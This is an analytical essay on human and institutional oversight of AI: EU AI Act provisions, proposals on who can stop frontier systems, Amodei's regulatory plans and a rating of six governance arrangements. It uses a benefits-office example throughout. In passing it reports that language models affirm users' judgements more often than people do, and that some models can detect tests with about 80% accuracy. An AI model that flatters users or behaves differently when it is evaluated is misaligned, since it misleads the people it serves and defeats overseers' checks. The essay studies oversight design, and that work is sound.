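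Both articles depend on someone checking that organisations comply. Developers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance with the AI Act. In *The “Governance Turn” in EU Digital Policy*, Stockreiter (2025) analysed two of the EU's digital laws and interviewed 16 officials, experts and campaigners in Brussels. She argues that the laws' instruments leave technology companies considerable room for manoeuvre.

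### Distrusting overseers and connecting them

Johann Laux starts from the evidence that overseers are unreliable. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows from democratic government, which limits the damage untrustworthy rulers can do instead of depending on trustworthy ones. His principles include giving reasons, limiting terms of office, deciding in groups and letting courts review the result.

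In the benefits office, caseworkers would have to give reasons for confirming a stop as well as for rejecting one. They might also move to other work after six months, before they got into the habit of approving the software's output. If a stop could make someone lose their home, two caseworkers might each review the case, and either could block the stop.

Pairs of caseworkers catch more errors per case but review fewer cases. Suppose each caseworker detects 60% of errors, and their mistakes are independent. A pair misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, so it catches 84%. If the office can review 180 random cases a day with one caseworker per case, and nine of those cases are wrongful stops, it catches about five. With pairs, it can review only 90 cases, which include four or five wrongful stops, and it catches about four. Pairs therefore make sense for the most serious cases but not for all cases.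 The two caseworkers also look at the same screen, so they will often make the same mistake, and the real detection rate will be below 84%.

Isabella Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this focus on the person at the screen leaves out too much, because the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction and is not just an individual possession. Banks considers three kinds of relationship especially important: those among the professionals who use a system, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people affected by their decisions.

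AI can weaken the first of these, because someone who gets a confident answer from a machine has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. The benefits office could respond by having its caseworkers discuss five difficult cases together each week, including some they disagree on.

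An hour's meeting with developers could have exposed the fault with shared tenancies, which engineers and caseworkers had each left the other to deal with. Claimants could also tell caseworkers things that aren't in any record, such as why someone has just changed her address and bank account.

Banks argues this in an essay and does not test whether better relationships reduce errors. Colleagues can also talk one another into the same mistake, and a good relationship gives a claimant no power if it breaks down. A sympathetic caseworker can still confirm the stop, and the claimant then needs a right of appeal.

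### A stop that someone has tested

A well-connected caseworker may discover a serious fault and have no power to act on it. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues about the companies that build the most advanced AI, distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. The stop button in Article 14 provides technical control, but it does little unless someone is allowed to press it without asking the director, who bought the software and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

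Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system and who is responsible for letting it run, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. They want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that people have used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested it, the company must say so.

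The test is useful because it rules out vague answers such as "We have a robust oversight framework", which fails on every point. The benefits office might instead answer that Ms Okafor, the deputy director, has been able to suspend the software since 1 March, that staff challenged 40 of its settings and changed 12, and that in a drill on 9 June she halted it in 14 minutes and every payment still went out on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are alert or that developers are careless.

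One proposal would require people to record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it and anyone who overrode a warning. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a short written purpose and only the permissions needed for that purpose, and would switch off on a set date unless someone extended its use.

Another such institution is an independent supervisor with an office inside each laboratory. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The laboratories would all contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so that no laboratory pays its own supervisor.

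The last measure compares how long a company takes to build a system with how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose the benefits software's supplier releases a new version every 30 days and a review takes 45 days. After 360 days, the supplier has released 12 versions and the reviewers have finished checking eight, leaving four without a completed review. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They warn that a company can manipulate both figures, and that a review finished on time may still be wrong. The office could refuse any new version until the reviewers have finished checking the previous one.

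Banking provides evidence both for and against giving a supervisor strong powers. Bank supervisors can start with a question and escalate to an order or revoke the bank's licence, and a bank that knows this is more likely to respond to the question. But the Swiss supervisor had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, though never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor can have the power to stop something and still wait too long, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have someone record and review decisions not to act.

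They do not claim to have shown that their measures work, and three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so those three have a stake in the idea. Naming a person can also make that person too cautious. They give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and they would judge a decision by whether it was reasonable at the time rather than by how it turned out. Their three questions cover people inside an organisation and its official checkers but not what the people affected by a system can do, so a laboratory could answer all three very well while its customers had no way to contest anything.

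### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, and compared this to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues replied that the plan left out what makes bank supervision work, because the evaluators had no independent funding, no escalating powers and no way to stop anything. Evaluators who can only publish reports are closer to auditors than to bank supervisors.

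In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Although he opposes a general pause, the law would also make a laboratory wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

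The power to block training is the largest change, because someone outside the company could stop training before a dangerous model existed. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to use what they learn. Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the model. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand unauthorised traffic they had already seen.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. There are good reasons to suspect it when a leading company proposes rules for its own industry. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Rosenbacke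 and colleagues also accept that large laboratories can bear the fixed costs of oversight most easily.

A law limited to the leading laboratories would spare most small companies, but it could still protect those laboratories from a competitor about to join them. However, a power to block training would also bind Anthropic, possibly at great cost, and a rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it. Strict safety standards, for example, benefit passengers even if they also benefit established airlines.

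The charge is easier to judge from the details of a law than from the motives of the person proposing it. Sacks will probably be right if the laboratories choose the evaluators, pay them and set the threshold for "risky" training, but the charge is much weaker if an independent body does all three. Legislators could also require officials who regulate the laboratories to wait several years before working for one.

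The government could also abuse the power, a danger that Sacks's charge does not cover. The June 2026 export-control order showed that the government can cut off access to a model on unpublished evidence. A law like the one Amodei proposes should require officials to publish their reasons, put a time limit on each block and let a court review it quickly.

The same four questions show how differently the designs distribute power:

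| Design | Who can see | Who can stop | Who can contest | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The overseer, through the system's interface | The overseer, if the employer allows it | Article 14 gives affected people no right to contest | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Article 22 | The organisation, and the person affected if they ask | Nobody stops the whole system, only a decision | The person affected, unless another law sets different safeguards | Data protection authorities and courts |
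| The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* | An independent team inside the laboratory | The same team, for a short list of actions | The laboratory, through a fast appeal | An independent body that publishes its own decisions |
| Amodei's November proposals | Evaluators inside laboratories and outside testers | The government, for risky training | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

The designs complement one another. An outside supervisor can halt software that Article 22 leaves running, and Article 22 helps individual claimants the supervisor may never hear from. A government could adopt several together, but it would then have to decide how much power each body should have.

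### Dividing authority among several bodies

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose dividing authority much more widely. They argue that lawmakers treat AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that these analogies produce conflicting rules. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. Their framework traces five kinds of power across the four actors: economic power, power over knowledge, power over public narratives, official authority and physical power.

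From this, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues derive a "federalized, polycentric" form of governance, in which several partly independent bodies have their own powers and keep watch on one another. It resembles a federal constitution, under which courts, legislatures and regional governments can limit one another. They assume that the country is already a liberal democracy with a market economy. This assumption matters because a dictator could set up four bodies and control all of them.

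If AI is called an actor, a benefits director could say that the software made its own decision, and the framework might seem to support her. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that they are describing how AI systems function, not claiming that the systems are persons. But a government can divide power over a system, and make clear who holds each power, without adopting this vocabulary. In the benefits office, the council could set the cap on stops, the supplier could run the software, claimants could elect members of a board that can reject updates, and a tribunal could hear appeals.

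Dividing power protects people from domination, in Pettit's sense, because nobody can use power over them unless someone else can intervene. The director could no longer stop a critic's payments without facing the tribunal, and a hostile council could not secretly rewrite the software's rules. Dividing power also causes delay. If the software wrongly stops payments to 100 households a day, a second approval that takes three days leaves 300 more households without money.

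How much division costs depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose that three bodies watch the benefits software. In a week with a serious fault, each has a 60% chance of noticing it. In a week without one, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

| Who must agree to halt the software | Chance of halting it when there is a fault | Chance of halting it by mistake |
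|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 94% | 14% |
| Two of the three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

If payments continue while the software is off, a mistaken halt means the office loses some fraud checks, whereas people may lose their homes if a fault is missed. The office should probably let any one body halt the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same arrangement for rocket launches, in which every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

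An office should need the consent of several bodies to use powers that harm people when misused, such as sharing fraud flags with landlords and banks. Refusing to share a flag does little harm, but a wrongful flag can exclude someone from housing. The office can still stop its software quickly while being slow to extend its power over people. The bodies also have to be independent in practice. If they all rely on the same monthly report from the supplier, they will tend to miss the same faults.

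Enforcement can fail when one body detects a violation and another has to act on it, as international nuclear inspection shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto sanctions. The agency's board formally found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

For the AI systems it supervises, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access and explanations, inspect premises and impose fines. EU law makes the office easier to check by requiring it to send a company its preliminary findings, give the company access to the case file and publish its decisions. The Court of Justice can also change or cancel its fines. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge must check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary.

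These safeguards mainly protect the companies under investigation. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system, and affected people can complain to a national authority. But someone who was wrongly denied a service has a smaller role in the proceedings than the company that supplied the software.

### How six existing arrangements compare

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI on six criteria. Legitimacy requires decisions to be justified in terms that the people they bind could accept. Accountability, following Bovens, requires those in charge to provide information, face debate and accept judgment. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt the system, and non-domination means that affected people can effectively contest decisions. Subsidiarity means that the lowest level of government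 that can handle a decision makes it, and resilience means that the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

| Arrangement | Non-domination | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical devices with AI | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
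| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspection by the IAEA, as a model for AI | Strained | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Voluntary commitments by leading AI laboratories | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

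The arrangements do worst on non-domination, where five of the six are strained or failing, and next worst on legitimacy, where four are. None is strong on either. Three are strained or failing on each of accountability, corrigibility and resilience, and one on subsidiarity.

Rost suggests that the difference lies in what people need to understand. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a system without knowing how it works, so better laws can improve corrigibility directly. But people find it harder to accept or contest decisions they don't understand. He expects this problem to grow as AI becomes more capable than its overseers.

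This explanation is plausible, but the rules of an appeal matter more than it implies. A claimant doesn't have to understand the benefits software if the office has to prove that she is not entitled to the money. Carney could overturn Robodebt claims without analysing complicated technology, but each ruling was binding only in its own case. Changing who bears the burden of proof and how far a ruling applies would make decisions easier to contest, however complex the software is.

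The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does best overall. It can order recalls and withdraw authorisation, and it has authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI. Rost particularly admires its approach to software that changes after approval. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make, and any other change triggers a new review. This applies Wiener's idea of a chess machine that learns freely within fixed rules. The benefits office could let its supplier adjust the weight of irregular earnings within an agreed range, but require a council vote before the software uses a new source of data.

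The weakness of the FDA's system is that companies largely report on their own devices once the devices are in use. The agency has also lost about 15% of its staff while the number of devices has grown. Even a good law needs people to carry it out. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both of the authorities that the AI Act required them to name by that August.

The UK institute has tested some of the most capable models in the world, but it depends on laboratories for access and cannot block a release. Even an evaluator with full access to a model may not know how it will behave in use, because some models can detect tests with about 80% accuracy. Nobody can count a model's hidden abilities the way IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges.

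Rost devised the framework and was the only person to rate the arrangements. A small change of judgement could alter some of his results. The EU AI Act has three strained ratings, while the UK institute has four that are strained or failing. But Rost marks the Act's "adequate" ratings for subsidiarity and resilience as borderline. If another rater lowered both to strained, the Act would have five strained ratings and do worse than the institute. None of the three borderline ratings concerns legitimacy or non-domination, so the results for those two criteria are somewhat sturdier.

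The ratings also cannot separate the effect of powerful AI from the effect of weak institutions. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems and have the weakest rules, but companies and governments chose to make them voluntary. Without them, the other AI arrangements have three, one, three and four strained or failing ratings, in order from the least capable systems to the most, which is not a clear trend. Rost accepts that legitimacy and non-domination may be difficult to achieve whenever officials exercise delegated power, with or without AI, and he presents his findings as hypotheses for other raters to test.

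His judgement that no institution could compel a leading laboratory to withdraw a model is also out of date, since the US government compelled one to do so in June 2026. That would raise the score for corrigibility but not for non-domination, because the people who lost access had almost no way to contest the order.

### Can more rules lead to less control?

Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that responding to weak institutions with more rules can make the problem worse. He separates formal governance, such as committees, policies and audits, from an organisation's actual ability to change what its AI systems do. He suggests that as regulation grows, formal governance can increase while this ability declines.

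Frimpong describes four ways in which this might happen, and each could occur in the benefits office:

- **Authority fragments.** The lawyers, auditors, data team and software team each approve part of the system, and nobody may change the whole.
- **Governance becomes symbolic.** The office sets up an ethics committee that meets every month but cannot reject anything.
- **Control moves outside.** The office remains responsible for the software while the supplier controls its updates.
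- **Authority is paralysed.** A caseworker finds a fault on Monday, but so many people must agree to a halt that the software is still running on Friday.

All four mechanisms are familiar problems, and Frimpong supports them with older research on bureaucracy. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, for example, argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to appear legitimate while their daily work continues unchanged. This research makes the mechanisms plausible but does not show that AI regulation reduces control. Frimpong says his paper is theoretical and does not test the hypothesis, and he does not claim that inversion happens in every organisation.

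Some of the evidence elsewhere points the other way. Rost rates the FDA, which enforces detailed rules and has strong powers of correction, much higher than the laboratories' voluntary commitments, which impose few outside constraints. This comparison covers only two arrangements and relies on one rater, but it suggests that the content of rules matters more than their number. For example, control increases when a rule lets an inspector halt the software within an hour, but decreases when a rule requires a fifth signature before anyone may halt it.

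Frimpong's third mechanism also has less to do with regulation than the others. The benefits office could lose control to its supplier without any AI regulation, simply because it no longer employs people who understand the software. A rule that let the office inspect and reject updates would help it regain control.

Governments write more rules for systems that are already dangerous or hard to control, so if heavily regulated systems turn out to be harder to stop, the regulation may not be the cause. A better test of the hypothesis would measure the same organisation before and after a new rule, for instance by timing how long it takes to halt a system in a drill and counting how many people have to agree.

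The EU's postponed dates make this possible. From December 2027, a benefits office that buys new AI software will have to use a system that complies with Article 14, while a similar office that keeps its old software may have until August 2030. Researchers could run the same drill in both offices before and after December 2027. The comparison would be imperfect, because the new software might be more complex. But if the first office became slower at halting its software mainly because more people had to sign, that would be some direct evidence for Frimpong's argument, and the office would know which signatures to remove.
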